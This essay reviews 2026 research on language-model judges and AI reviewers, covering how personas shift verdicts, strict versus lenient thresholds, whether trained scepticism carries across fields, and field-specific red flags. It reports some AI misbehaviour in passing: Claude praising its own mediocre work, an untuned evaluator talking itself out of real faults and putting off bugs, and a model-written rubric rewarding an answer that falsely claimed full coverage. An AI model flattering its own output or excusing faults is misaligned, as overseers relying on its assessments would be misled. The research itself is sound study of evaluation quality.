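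A judge's threshold for passing an answer can also change while its accuracy stays about the same. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, judge answers to 600 very hard questions with the correct answers supplied. They varied the amount of detail in the prompt rather than the persona, which changed accuracy by only 0.4 points on average. But wrong answers that the judges had passed made up 81.3% of their errors with the shortest prompt and 52.4% with the longest.

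At the study's average accuracy of 96.5%, a judge makes about 21 errors in 600 verdicts. Those errors shift from roughly 17 wrong answers passed and 4 right answers failed to roughly 11 wrong answers passed and 10 right answers failed. A team that worries about missed faults would care about that difference, but couldn't see it from accuracy alone. There could be a smaller shift of the same kind behind Qwen3-14B's 0.08 points.

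### Disputed standards or weak models?

One explanation for these results is that personas matter most when the standard is in dispute. The instructions for reviewing a conference paper leave a lot open, which the persona helps to settle, while a judge who only has to compare two answers has little left to settle. The rival explanation is that personas easily sway weak models, and stronger ones will largely ignore them.

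Laddha and colleagues' results support the rival explanation, up to a point. Two models lost more than ten points on a task that gave them the correct answer, and a disputed standard can't explain that loss. But size and general accuracy don't fully explain this weakness. Phi-4-mini and Qwen3-4B are about the same size and scored almost the same without a persona when they reasoned at length. The strict persona then lowered Phi-4-mini's score by 11.9 points and Qwen3-4B's by only 0.1. Phi-4-mini may have had particular trouble choosing between two conflicting instructions.

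Model weakness also doesn't explain why the critical persona in the conference experiment rejected nearly everything. That persona ran on gpt-oss-120b, which is several times larger than any judge in the persona tests of Laddha and colleagues. They used the same model as a reference scorer elsewhere in their study.

In *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, Weng, Feng and Xie (2026) tested a stronger model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, using written policies instead of personas. The model read a record of what an AI agent had done and judged whether it was safe under a policy. Replacing a strict policy with a lenient one covering the same risks changed 118 of 200 verdicts (59%), all from unsafe to safe. Rewording a policy without changing its meaning changed verdicts no more often than repeating an identical prompt did. On average, then, the model's verdicts depended on the policy's standard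 rather than its wording, which suggests that stronger models can be swayed too.

The same study gives less support to the idea that disputed cases are the ones where the judge's verdict flips. Weng and colleagues counted a case as ambiguous if its human labels differed under strict and lenient standards. Changing the policy flipped the smaller GPT-5.4-mini's verdicts on 70.0% of the ambiguous cases, but also on 58.7% of the clear ones. The judge seems to have relaxed its standard more than the human labelers did.

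In their tests with supplied answers, Vaugrante and Hagendorff found that a change in prompt detail altered 2.5% of all verdicts and 17.5% of those on 47 ambiguous items. They called an item ambiguous when fewer than 90% of their judge set-ups agreed on it, so verdicts on those items were bound to vary. Changing only how long the models reasoned altered 13.5% of verdicts on the ambiguous items, with no statistically significant effect. Much of the 17.5% may therefore be ordinary instability, so it is not strong support for the dispute explanation.

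Search engines are another test, because people often disagree about whether a document answers a query. *Persona Conditioning as an Assessor-Sensitivity Probe for LLM-Based IR Evaluation* (Mohtadi, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2026) had six older models grade documents, then ranked search systems by the grades. The models took five roles, including a topic expert, an evidence checker and a deliberately mismatched assessor. For a query about whether teachers should notify parents about state testing, one mismatched persona was a nightclub interior designer. Most grades still stayed close to those from a standard prompt. The personas made grades somewhat stricter or more lenient, but seldom reversed them.

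On short, mostly factual queries, personas changed a search system's rank by an average of 5.19 places when LLaMA-3.1-8B was the judge and 0.80 places with the much larger LLaMA-3.1-70B. This fits the weak-model explanation, although ranks changed more with GPT-4o than with the smaller GPT-4o-mini. On longer, more open-ended queries, the average change rose to 2.21 places for LLaMA-3.1-70B, as the dispute explanation would predict, but fell slightly for four of the six models. Places in two different rankings aren't strictly comparable, so the results don't clearly support either explanation.

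The explanations probably cover different situations. When the right answer is fixed, changing the verdict because of a persona is a mistake, and some weaker models make it often. When the standard is open, the persona supplies part of it, so a model that changes its verdict is doing what the user asked. Better models should make fewer mistakes when the answer is fixed, but there is little reason to expect them to ignore a persona on disputed work, and they may follow it more faithfully.

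### When a strict reviewer is worth its false alarms

Suppose a team makes 1,000 code changes, of which 100 are faulty, and can choose between two reviewers. The figures are invented.

| | Strict | Lenient |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faults found | 90 | 60 |
| Misses | 10 | 40 |
| False alarms | 270 | 45 |
| Precision | 25% | 57% |
| Recall | 90% | 60% |

Let M be the cost of a miss and F the cost of a false alarm. The strict reviewer's mistakes cost 10M + 270F and the lenient one's cost 40M + 45F. The strict reviewer is cheaper when 30M is greater than 225F, that is, when

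M > 7.5 × F

If a false alarm wastes 20 minutes of a developer's time, a missed fault has to be worse than losing two and a half hours. Many faults in payment software would be, but a fault in a script that someone will run once might not be.

Accuracy would be a bad way to choose between the two reviewers because it counts a miss and a false alarm as equally bad. The lenient reviewer is correct on 915 of the 1,000 changes and the strict one on 720, so the lenient one would score higher even if a single missed fault could bankrupt the company. A reviewer that never reported anything would be correct on 900.

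The result also depends on how many changes are faulty. In the example, the strict reviewer catches 90% of faulty changes and wrongly flags 30% of sound ones, while the lenient reviewer catches 60% and wrongly flags 5%. The next table keeps those rates fixed and varies the number of faulty changes.

| Faulty changes in 1,000 | Extra faults the strict reviewer finds | Extra false alarms | A miss must cost more than |
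| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 6 | 245 | 41 false alarms |
| 100 | 30 | 225 | 7.5 false alarms |
| 500 | 150 | 125 | 0.8 false alarms |

In general, if q is the share of changes that are faulty, the break-even cost of a miss, counted in false alarms, is

(difference in false-alarm rates ÷ difference in recall) × (1 − q) ÷ q

Here the first part is 0.25 ÷ 0.30. A team whose code improves should therefore consider a more lenient reviewer, even if it thinks faults are just as serious as before. The strict persona that helped when half the changes were broken would mostly waste people's time if only one in fifty were.

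### Emergency doctors and routine patients

*The Persona Paradox* (Abdullahi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026), a study of medical personas, shows what can happen when the mix of cases changes. Five medical language models decided whether patients should stay at home, seek routine care or go to an emergency department. The models were making first decisions rather than reviewing finished work, but they faced the same trade-off between false alarms and misses. Sending a low-risk patient to the emergency department resembles a false alarm, and sending a high-risk patient home resembles a miss.

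Each persona was a single sentence telling the model it was, for example, an emergency department physician. The emergency personas raised accuracy by about 20 points on 1,466 patients with suspected strokes or related attacks, but often lowered it by about 10 points on 201 routine cases. Averaged over all the cases, the gain was only modest.

Abdullahi and colleagues also found that medical roles made the models more likely to choose emergency care, by up to 21 percentage points for one model. This probably explains much of the pattern, because choosing emergency care more readily helps when many patients are in danger and causes errors when few are. The emergency persona had the same instruction in both settings, but it looked like expertise in one and poor judgement in the other.

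They then described the emergency physician as "cautious" or "bold", and the two models differed in opposite directions. HuatuoGPT-o1-72B sent 72% of patients to emergency care as a cautious physician and 69% as a bold one, while MedGemma-27B sent 85% as a cautious physician and 87% as a bold one. Both models sent slightly more patients to emergency care under either description than when the persona was just an emergency physician. The words are ambiguous, since a cautious doctor might send more people to hospital to be safe or might hesitate to alarm them.

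Weng and colleagues' written policies had a much more predictable effect. A strict policy might forbid "any violation" and its lenient counterpart only "clear and significant violations". Across five judges, switching from strict to lenient changed 516 verdicts, 515 of them from unsafe to safe, though the size of the change varied from 32% to 71% of verdicts. The models and tasks were different, so this isn't a direct comparison with the medical personas, but it suggests that a team can better control the direction of a change by writing the threshold down. For example, "Report a possible data leak even if you cannot confirm it, but report a naming problem only if it would mislead a reader" leaves much less open to interpretation than "be cautious".

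## Does general scepticism carry over from one field to another?

A team that tells its reviewer to be strict usually wants general scepticism, a set of habits that would help with any kind of work. A sceptical reviewer doubts a claim until it sees support, asks for evidence where there is none, looks for what the author has left out, and doesn't excuse the faults it finds. A good sceptic also doubts its own objections, because severity alone can lead a reviewer to reject correct answers, as the strict personas did.

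General scepticism helps a reader notice faults, but judging which ones matter takes knowledge of the field. If a drug trial enrolled 200 patients and reports results for 170, any careful reader can notice that 30 are missing and ask what happened to them. A reader from outside medicine would have to guess whether the loss is alarming, because that depends on the disease, the length of the trial and how many patients similar trials lose.

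If the habits carry over, an organisation could use one sceptical reviewer everywhere and give it a short description of what matters in each field. If they don't, every field needs its own reviewer.

### Training a critic on conference papers

Ryu, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *PaperCritic*, tested this by training a small model to criticise machine-learning papers and then giving it other kinds of work. They first asked seven AI researchers to rate criticisms of papers and explain their ratings, and drew two requirements from the answers:

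- A criticism is **sound** if it relies on correct premises, judged by the paper or by knowledge in the field.
- It is **substantive** if it gives at least a moderate reason to doubt one of the paper's main claims or the central evidence behind it.

A complaint about a badly labeled chart may be sound, but it usually isn't substantive. A complaint that the authors tried their method on only one dataset could be substantive, but it is unsound if they tried it on three. One false premise that matters to a criticism makes it unsound. If a reviewer writes "there is no evidence for this" about a weakly supported claim, the criticism is unsound because some evidence exists, even though the reviewer's doubts are reasonable.

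Ryu and colleagues collected about 23,000 criticisms of 989 papers submitted between 2020 and 2023 to ICLR, the conference in the persona experiment. Human reviewers wrote 62% of the criticisms and a language model wrote the rest. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rated 27% of all the criticisms as sound and substantive, 28% as sound but minor, and 45% as unsound or impossible to verify. On a sample of 226 criticisms, GPT-5.4 agreed with three human experts about as well as the experts agreed with one another.

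The training had two stages. A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with 4 billion parameters, which is small for a language model, first learned to imitate the good criticisms. It then wrote its own reviews and received a score for each one, and the training made high-scoring reviews more likely. The score combines precision, here the share of the review's criticisms that are sound and substantive, with recall, the share of the known good criticisms of that paper that the review also makes. A vaguer version of a known criticism doesn't count. If P is precision and R is recall, the score is

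F1 = 2 × P × R ÷ (P + R)

A review with 90% precision and 10% recall scores 18%, while one with 50% on both scores 50%. The model therefore can't score well by making one safe remark or by listing every possible objection.

When Ryu and colleagues left the recall part out of the score, the model made few criticisms, with a precision of 65.0% and a recall of 10.3%. When they left out the soundness check instead, the model made many criticisms, but about seven in eight were invalid. Precision fell from 47.4% with the full score to 13.1%, while recall rose slightly to 53.0%.

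On 100 ICLR papers held out for testing, the full training raised PaperCritic's average F1 from 11.2 to 45.1. Claude Opus 5, a far larger general-purpose model from Anthropic, scored 39.1. Opus 5 found more of the known good criticisms (73.8% against PaperCritic's 51.4%), but PaperCritic scored higher on these papers because it was more selective. Only 29.3% of Opus 5's criticisms were sound and substantive.

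### From papers to code, contracts and stories

Ryu and colleagues then tested the model on four kinds of work outside its training: papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, code changes, contracts with planted legal problems, and deliberately damaged stories. The table also shows the model after the imitation stage alone. Ryu and colleagues calculated F1 for each piece of work and then averaged the scores, so the average F1 can be lower than both precision and recall.

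| Work | Measure | Before training | After imitation | After training with the score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nature-family papers | Precision | 34.0% | 40.9% | 76.3% |
| | Recall | 30.0% | 33.3% | 49.7% |
| | F1 | 22.7 | 26.8 | 58.7 |
| Code changes | Precision | 7.7% | 3.3% | 8.3% |
| | Recall | 8.9% | 1.0% | 17.0% |
| | F1 | 7.2 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| Contracts | Precision | 13.7% | 9.0% | 14.7% |
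| | Recall | 15.0% | 11.5% | 37.3% |
| | F1 | 13.8 | 8.9 | 20.1 |
| Stories | Recall | 78.0% | 74.0% | 90.0% |

The model improved on all four, and most on the Nature-family papers. These cover biology, physics and medicine, but they make claims and support them with evidence in much the same way as machine-learning papers.

Outside science, recall rose far more than precision. The trained model raised almost twice as many of the issues that human reviewers had found in the code, and two and a half times as many of the problems planted in the contracts, but its comments were hardly more likely to be right. The selectivity it had learned on conference papers mostly didn't carry over. The model also still missed 83% of the human reviewers' comments on code, so a team could hardly rely on it to review code.

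Precision was low partly because of how Ryu and colleagues counted correct comments. A comment on code counted as correct only if it matched an issue that a human reviewer had raised, so a real bug that the humans had overlooked counted as a false alarm. In the contracts, only comments on the planted problems counted as correct. The nearly flat precision could therefore hide some improvement. The story test did not measure precision. It was scored only on whether any of the model's comments addressed the story's biggest problem, so wrong comments did not lower the score.

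Imitation alone made the model worse at reviewing code, contracts and stories. It had probably learned what machine-learning reviewers tend to complain about, such as missing comparisons with rival methods, which is little help in checking a payment function. Training with the score more than made up for this decline, so that training must have reinforced something less tied to the subject.

The model may have carried over a way of asking questions. None of its criticisms of conference papers contained the words "can you" after imitation training, but 72% did after the full training, typically to ask whether the authors could provide evidence for a particular step. GPT-5.4 rated these criticisms as sound more often than the others. A request for evidence makes sense in almost any field, and it is hard to get wrong because it asserts very little. The model may also have carried over a habit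 of being thorough. The trained model's reviews of conference papers were about 50% longer than the original model's for the same number of comments, and a longer comment has more chances to touch on a known problem.

The model also had help with the new fields. For code, it was instructed to look for problems such as security and reliability faults and to ignore style. For contracts, it received extracts from the relevant law. The untrained model had the same help, so this doesn't explain the improvement. But a sceptical model might do worse without a description of the field, which the experiment didn't test.

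### The grader's part in the results

GPT-5.4 graded both the training data and the tests. The smaller model that checked soundness during PaperCritic's training had also learned from GPT-5.4's judgements, so PaperCritic may have learned GPT-5.4's preferences as well as how to criticise papers.

To check for this, Ryu and colleagues regraded the ICLR test with Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. PaperCritic scored 44.4 and Claude Opus 5 scored 33.1, so the first result doesn't seem to depend on the grader. But they didn't repeat the check on the other kinds of work, so the evidence that scepticism carries over relies on GPT-5.4's grading alone.

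The risk is greatest for the Nature-family papers. Most of the gain there was in precision, which depended on GPT-5.4's judgement of whether each criticism was correct, significant and well supported. For code and contracts, GPT-5.4 mainly checked whether two comments described the same problem, which is less subjective. The modest gains on code and contracts are therefore easier to trust than the large gain on Nature-family papers.

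Seven human experts each compared PaperCritic's review of one conference paper with a review by DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a larger Chinese model, and five preferred PaperCritic's. This is only weak support, because PaperCritic would win at least five of seven comparisons about 23% of the time if the two were equally good.

### A sceptical judge for web pages and applications

In Anthropic's application-building experiments, described in March 2026, an engineer tuned an evaluator to judge the design of web pages, then adapted it to judge whole applications.

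The engineer used a separate evaluator because Claude, when asked to assess its own work, tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. The separate evaluator was also too generous at first, since it too was a language model and inclined to favour language models' output. But the engineer found it much easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a model critical of its own work.

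Prabaker and Wilson (2026), two Anthropic employees, suggest why in a talk about the same work, *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)*. People can recognise a flaw in a painting or a meal without being able to produce a better one. A separate evaluator also has no investment in the author's approach, so it can reject it more easily. Both explanations are plausible, but the experiments did not test them.

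According to Prabaker and Wilson, the untuned evaluator talked itself out of real faults, put off bugs it found instead of requiring a fix, and tested so superficially that it missed faults in less obvious features. These weaknesses have little to do with web design. When someone at the talk asked whether the tuning was specific to each project, Prabaker replied that it was meant to capture weaknesses that recur in the models. Another field would still need its own standards of quality.

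The move from web pages to applications followed that division. The engineer kept the separate evaluator, the use of written criteria and the practice of having the evaluator use the product in a browser before grading it. The criteria changed from design quality, originality, craft and functionality to product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Functionality on a web page had meant whether visitors could find their way around, but in an application the evaluator also had to check that data reached the database.

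In one comparison, Claude built a program for making simple video games. Working alone, it produced something that looked finished, but the game's characters didn't respond to the keyboard. The full system produced a playable game, at more than 20 times the cost. Besides the evaluator, the full system included an agent that planned the work, and each setup was run only once, so the improvement can't be attributed to the evaluator alone. With a newer model, the engineer found that the evaluator still helped on work at the edge of the model's abilities, but was an unnecessary expense on easier tasks.

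Scepticism couldn't make up for Claude's inability to hear. In a music program, the evaluator noticed that users couldn't drag sound clips along the timeline and that the record button didn't record. But people who listened to the music Claude made with the program thought it was poor.

The criteria for web pages also included the phrase "the best designs are museum quality". The engineer noticed that such wording made the designs converge on a particular look. Both the author and the evaluator had the criteria in their instructions, so it isn't clear which caused this. Even before the evaluator gave any feedback, the first drafts were better than those Claude made without the criteria, which suggests that the author was acting on the wording directly.

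"Museum quality" describes a taste as well as a high standard. An evaluator given that phrase might mark down a hospital's booking form for looking plain, even if patients find it easy to use. A team that reuses a sceptical prompt in a new field should therefore look for words that imply a taste, as well as for obvious references to the old field.

### Facts and customs

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026) had scientists judge how well general-purpose models review papers in specialised fields. The 45 scientists spent 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 Nature-family papers in their own areas. Some criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and the rest from three AI reviewers. The scientists rated whether each criticism was correct, then whether a correct one was significant, and finally whether it had enough evidence. They also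 named the best and worst human reviewer of each paper.

| Reviewer | Correct | Correct, significant and well supported |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Best human reviewer | 92.3% | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 50.2% |
| Worst human reviewer | 79.1% | 36.2% |

The AI reviewers made more mistakes than the best human, but a larger share of GPT-5.2's criticisms than of the best human's met all three requirements. The other two models showed no statistically significant difference from the best human in this share. The AI reviewers could make at most five criticisms per paper, while human reviews contained almost nine on average. Kim and colleagues see this limit as a stricter test for the AI reviewers. It may also have raised their scores, because a reviewer limited to five criticisms has less reason to mention spelling mistakes.

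The scientists' written comments are more informative about which skills carry over. Of 132 comments about strengths, 45 praised the AI reviewers' statistical and methodological rigour, 28 their inspection of the code and 15 their ability to spot contradictions between parts of a paper. One scientist was impressed that a model had compared a paper's code with its text, which the scientist seldom did because it takes so long. All of these skills are forms of general scepticism, though most people lack the patience to apply it this thoroughly.

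Of 260 comments about weaknesses, the largest group (54) concerned unfamiliarity with a field's norms, and the next largest (46) concerned demands that were too harsh or unrealistic. But 27 of the comments about strengths praised the models' grasp of specialised technical points. The AI reviewers seem to have handled the technical content of these fields better than the norms.

In one case, GPT-5.2 objected that a particle-physics paper didn't include enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis. The expert agreed that the details were missing but called the criticism irrelevant. The physicists worked at CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, which keeps such material internally, and nobody in the field expects a paper to include it.

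Claude Opus 4.5 made a similar mistake about a paper on farming and biodiversity. The paper projected species losses around the world using statistical models that explained between 5% and 36% of the variation in biodiversity through factors such as crop yield. Claude called the models weakly predictive. "I think the AI does not understand how hard ecology is!" the expert wrote, adding that 36% was impressive. In a controlled laboratory experiment, the same figure might be a warning sign.

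Another paper used maps of gene activity in healthy brains to help explain changes in patients with psychiatric and neurological disorders. Claude objected that gene activity might differ in the patients. This was true, but no equivalent map existed for patients, so the researchers could only have acknowledged the limitation. A reviewer needs to know what evidence is available in a field to tell a careless omission from an unavoidable one.

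In all three cases the reviewer had its facts right but misjudged how much they mattered. That doesn't prove the experts were right about everything, because a field's customs can protect weak work as well as reasonable compromises. Outsiders still can't reproduce the physics result, and the ecologist's defence of 36% doesn't cover the model that explained 5%. In a fourth case, GPT-5.2 criticised a paper on bacteria for claiming too much, and the expert called its request for clearer limits "harsh, but correct".

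Specialists also disagree about how serious a criticism is. Where two scientists rated the same criticisms, they agreed on 86% of judgements about correctness but only 60% of those about significance. An AI reviewer that learned one expert's sense of what is serious would still annoy some of that expert's colleagues.

The third-largest group of complaints (37) was about a failure of general scepticism, in which the AI reviewer reported that something was missing when it was in the paper. Gemini's review of a paper about a powerful MRI scanner said the paper didn't describe how the researchers had made the images, but the description was there, without a heading of its own. Kim and colleagues attribute these mistakes to the models losing track of material across long files. Looking for what is missing is a good habit in any field, but only if the reviewer searches the paper properly first.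 PaperCritic's soundness check penalises this kind of mistake.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all released newer models since this study. Claude Opus 4.7 did no better overall than Opus 4.5 on an automated test that Kim and colleagues built from the study, with an F1 of 50.5 against 50.9. The test doesn't measure knowledge of customs separately, and later models may have more of it.

### Which habits travel

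Some mistakes are common to many fields, and warnings about them are useful in each. In *CritICL*, Wu, He and colleagues (2026) gave a model critiques of other models' wrong answers before it solved a problem. On two sets of mathematics problems, its average score was 56.3% with ordinary worked examples, 58.4% with critiques of science answers and 59.7% with critiques of mathematics answers. The science critiques thus produced 2.1 of the 3.4 points gained with mathematics critiques. Wu and colleagues suggest that false assumptions, overlooked conditions and skipped steps occur in both fields, while misapplied formulas and confused scientific concepts are more field-specific.

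Scepticism carries over more easily between similar fields. The critic model in *Steer, Don't Solve* (2026) was trained only on Python work, but it helped coding agents solve 2 percentage points more problems in nine other languages. One agent's rate rose from 9.7% to 11.7%. Different languages often have similar bugs, so this result gives little evidence of whether scepticism learned on code would carry over to contracts.

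A critic's comments seem to carry over to distant fields better than its verdicts do. *Critique-RL* (2025) describes a critic for mathematics answers that judged correctness with 93.0% accuracy on a test from its own field. On TheoremQA, a set of questions that also covers physics, engineering and finance, its accuracy was 51.1%. Only 21.6% of the answers there were right before the critic's feedback, so rejecting every answer would have been more accurate. Its comments still helped the answering model raise its score to 30.4%. The answering model could use a good objection and perhaps ignore a bad one, whereas a system that accepted or rejected answers based on the critic's verdict would have been wrong about half the time.

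Overall, the evidence supports only limited transfer between fields. The habits that carry over best require only the work under review, such as comparing a claim with its evidence, checking one section against another, running the program and asking about a missing step. Judgements of severity carry over badly because they depend on what a field can achieve and what its members take for granted, so they have to come from a field-specific rubric or someone who knows the field.

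It is less clear whether refusing to excuse a fault carries over. Anthropic's engineer could write it into a prompt, and it would probably work in any field where the reviewer recognises real faults. In a field whose customs the reviewer doesn't know, it would also make the reviewer persist in its complaint about the ecologists' 36%. A team that moves a sceptical reviewer to a new field can keep the instructions about checking evidence but should rewrite those about severity. It should also let the reviewer ask questions for a while before allowing it to block anyone's work.

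## Which red flags need knowledge of the field?

A citation to a source that doesn't exist is a serious fault in law, medicine or history, and a reviewer can catch it without training in any of them. Many other red flags require knowledge of the field. A reviewer without it may miss them, or flag them where they don't indicate a problem.

### Three red flags from three fields

In financial spreadsheets, a number typed into a formula can be a red flag. Krumdick, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *FrontierFinance*, had AI agents build spreadsheets that forecast companies' finances, and the agents often typed fixed values where formulas belonged. A general critic might check that the totals add up and call such a spreadsheet complete. A financial analyst would object that changing the growth assumption at the top of the sheet wouldn't change the forecast if "5% growth" is typed into every year's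 formula. But a typed number is correct in an input cell, such as one that sets the tax rate at 25%. One of the tasks required blue text for inputs and black for formulas, a house style that helps a reviewer who knows it avoid false alarms.

Physicians wrote the grading criteria for HealthBench, OpenAI's collection of 5,000 realistic health conversations. Under one criterion, quoted in *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), an answer loses eight points for recommending a double dose of warfarin after a missed one. A general critic might only ask for a source, because catching up on a missed dose sounds sensible. A pharmacist would know that warfarin thins the blood and that a double dose could cause dangerous bleeding. But a reviewer that flagged every double dose would be wrong about many contraceptive pills, where the usual advice after missing one is to take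 it when you remember, even if that means taking two in a day.

Machine-learning researchers worry about leaked test data. Suppose a team trains a model to find tumours in scans, and some of the test scans come from patients whose other scans were in the training data. The model may be recognising patients rather than tumours. A general critic might ask the team to repeat the experiment and be reassured by a matching score. But Hullman (2026) points out in *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review* that leakage can produce false results that replicate reliably. A specialist would ask how the team divided the patients between training and testing. The overlap could be harmless if the model is meant to follow known patients over time and all the test scans are later than the training scans.

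A critic that has learned to request evidence, like the one trained on conference papers, could generate fair questions in all three cases and still accept a bad answer.

### Hullman's two kinds of filter

Specialists also disagree about some of their own red flags. Hullman, a computer scientist at Northwestern University, argued in June 2026 that developers of AI reviewers are automating checks for several signs whose meaning is still disputed.

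The argument depends on distinguishing two uses of automated checks. Integrity filtering checks that work is what its authors say it is: the references exist, the text isn't plagiarised, and the authors' code and data give the reported results. A failure reveals a real problem, but poor work can still pass. Epistemic filtering uses signs such as replication (getting a similar result from new data) or preregistration (publishing the analysis plan before collecting the data) to judge how credible or valuable the work is.

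Hullman gathered 40 recent papers on AI and the evaluation of science and kept the 23 that explicitly linked something a machine can detect to research quality. Hullman lists eleven such signs from these papers, including statistical significance, novelty and coverage of earlier literature. The papers often justified their signs by appealing to the science reform movement, and gave evidence only that an AI system could detect them. One proposal described methodological rigour and coherence of argument as "objective" criteria for deciding which papers get human reviewers. Because Hullman kept only papers that made this link, the survey can't show how common it is among all developers.

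Hullman argues that decades of research on scientific methods have produced no set of signs that is both necessary and sufficient for good research. Replication isn't sufficient, because a result caused by leaked data can still replicate. It isn't necessary either, since a real improvement may fail to replicate if the test is too small or too noisy. Preregistration helps readers tell predictions from explanations made after seeing the results, but requiring it penalises exploratory work, which includes much of machine learning.

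Another popular sign is robustness, which researchers measure by running an analysis in many defensible ways and counting how often the result holds. If it holds in 70% of them, that doesn't make the claim 70% likely to be true, because the analyses aren't a random sample and experts disagree about which ones to count.

### What a sign is worth for a decision

A sign can be useful without being necessary or sufficient, as smoke is for finding fires. Hullman accepts this and shows how to calculate a sign's value for a particular decision. The value is V<sub>S</sub> − V<sub>0</sub>, where V<sub>S</sub> is the expected quality of the best decision with the sign and V<sub>0</sub> is the same quantity without it.

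Hullman applies this to a statistical model fitted to 100 psychology replication studies. A reviewer must decide whether to flag a claim, and wrongly flagging it counts as just as bad as wrongly letting it pass. In one version, the reviewer should flag a study if its effect is too weak compared with the noise. In the other, the reviewer should flag it if the reported effect goes in the wrong direction, such as when a treatment said to help actually harms.

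| What the reviewer knows about the study | Correct decisions about strength | Correct decisions about direction |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Neither sign | 79.4% | 78.3% |
| Whether the result was statistically significant | 84.3% | 78.3% |
| Whether it replicated | 86.2% | 78.3% |
| Both | 92.5% | 78.3% |

Together the two signs add 13.1 points to decisions about strength but don't improve decisions about direction. About 78% of the reported directions are right, and even after a failed replication a reported direction is at least as likely to be right as wrong, so the best policy is never to flag a direction as wrong.

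That zero depends on treating both mistakes as equally bad. If missing a harmful treatment is far worse than raising a false alarm, the reviewer should flag claims at a much lower probability of error, and a failed replication could then change the decision.

Hullman wants the makers of review tools to state, at a minimum, which sign they detect, what specific property it is meant to reveal, which decision it should affect and what must be true for the link to hold. They should also say when the sign fails, how reviewers might misread it and how authors might respond. If a tool checks for robustness, for example, authors might avoid methods that work very well in some conditions and badly in others. Hullman suggests that such a filter might have discouraged early work on language models.

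### Overloaded reviewers need some filter

Conferences and journals will filter papers in any case, because they receive too many to read carefully. Human reviewers also use the signs that Hullman criticises, usually without saying so. A tired reviewer may trust a paper because its main result is significant or because it mentions a preregistration. Hullman cites an analysis of 201 articles, only 14% of which had a review that mentioned looking at the preregistration. An automated reviewer could at least read the preregistration, and if the developer published the reviewer's rule, authors could challenge it.

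Hullman agrees with much of this and opposes a general ban on AI review, but isn't satisfied with the usual safeguard, in which AI raises flags and people decide what they mean. People often rely too heavily on flags they don't have time to check, and an average reviewer is unlikely to know how to use a flag that the tool's own developers can't explain.

The reply is therefore a good argument against a ban but not against Hullman's actual demand. An automated filter is easier to challenge than a tired reviewer's hunch only if someone has written down what the filter does. The filter also needs more care, because a flaw in a popular tool affects thousands of papers, far more than one reviewer's bad habit does.

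### Can a model play the specialist?

Specialists are expensive, so a team might ask a model to play one. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) had models write rubrics in five roles: user, domain expert, educator, AI researcher and linguist. In each role, the model reads a question and a sample answer, then writes a few yes-or-no criteria and gives each a weight from 1 to 3. Ordinary software pools the criteria and removes exact duplicates. An answer's score is the total weight of the criteria it meets divided by the weight of all the criteria.

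Across five models and three test sets, the pooled rubrics picked the better answer 3.1 to 16.4 percentage points more often than the strongest alternative. The table gives results for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B.

| Who "wrote" the rubric | RewardBench-2 | JudgeBench |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Domain expert | 33.0% | 44.5% |
| AI researcher | 33.9% | 42.0% |
| User | 34.4% | 36.2% |
| Linguist | 35.1% | 37.4% |
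| Educator | 37.8% | 44.8% |
| One general evaluator | 40.3% | 40.9% |
| One general evaluator, asked five times | 43.9% | 45.1% |
| All five roles | 51.2% | 55.1% |

The domain-expert role was the weakest on RewardBench-2 and the second best on JudgeBench. Its prompt describes someone with more than 15 years in the field and no tolerance for plausible mistakes, but supplies no facts about the field. Combining the roles helped more than asking a general evaluator five times, so the gain doesn't come only from repeating the request. Removing any one role usually made only a moderate difference. When a model merged similar criteria and removed conflicting ones, accuracy dropped by 5 to 15 points, perhaps because this discarded useful differences between the roles.

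JudgeBench involves picking the better of two answers, so random guessing would score about 50%. Most of the JudgeBench scores in the table are lower than that, probably because two answers often meet the same criteria and tie, which counts as a failure. A more varied rubric breaks more ties, which could explain part of the improvement.

Fu and colleagues also used the rubrics to train a small model and tested it on difficult HealthBench questions. It scored 32.1 overall when trained with the five-role rubrics and 28.7 with a general evaluator's rubrics. But nearly all of the gain was in communication (55.1 against 43.0) and following instructions (42.0 against 35.5). The model scored slightly lower on accuracy (24.3 against 25.8) and completeness. With the extra roles, the rubrics covered more ways for an answer to be unhelpful, but the roles don't seem to have added any medical knowledge.

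### Criteria from people who do the work

OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries, who have reviewed over 700,000 example answers. Their feedback becomes the criteria that OpenAI uses to grade its models.

Agnoli and colleagues used HealthBench's physician-written criteria to grade 3,474 of the AI-written summaries that Google shows above its search results. The summaries earned 38.2% of the available points. Where the physicians had anticipated a specific inaccurate or harmful claim, 22.2% of the summaries made it. The researchers also checked whether the cited pages supported the statements, as a general critic might think to do. Summaries that did well on this check were no more accurate by the physicians' criteria. Models graded both measures, and their errors could hide a weak relationship, but the result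 suggests that checking citations is a poor substitute for medical criteria.

OpenAI has since released a harder benchmark, HealthBench Professional, which covers consultations, documentation and medical research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, about a third of its examples come from doctors who were looking for weaknesses in the models. GPT-5.4, working in OpenAI's product for clinicians, scored 59.0. Doctors with unlimited time and internet access scored only 43.7 on criteria that other doctors had written, so the criteria may describe an ideal answer rather than ordinary good practice. A team that wanted to use them as a pass/fail test would first have to decide which omissions are serious.

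Models can write criteria much more cheaply than people can, but they often leave out the most important one. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a request for a program to convert every possible query from one type of database to another. The human rubric required an answer to state that this is unrealistic and to specify which queries it covers. The model's rubric required particular programming tools instead, so the model rejected the honest answer and accepted one that falsely claimed to handle every query.

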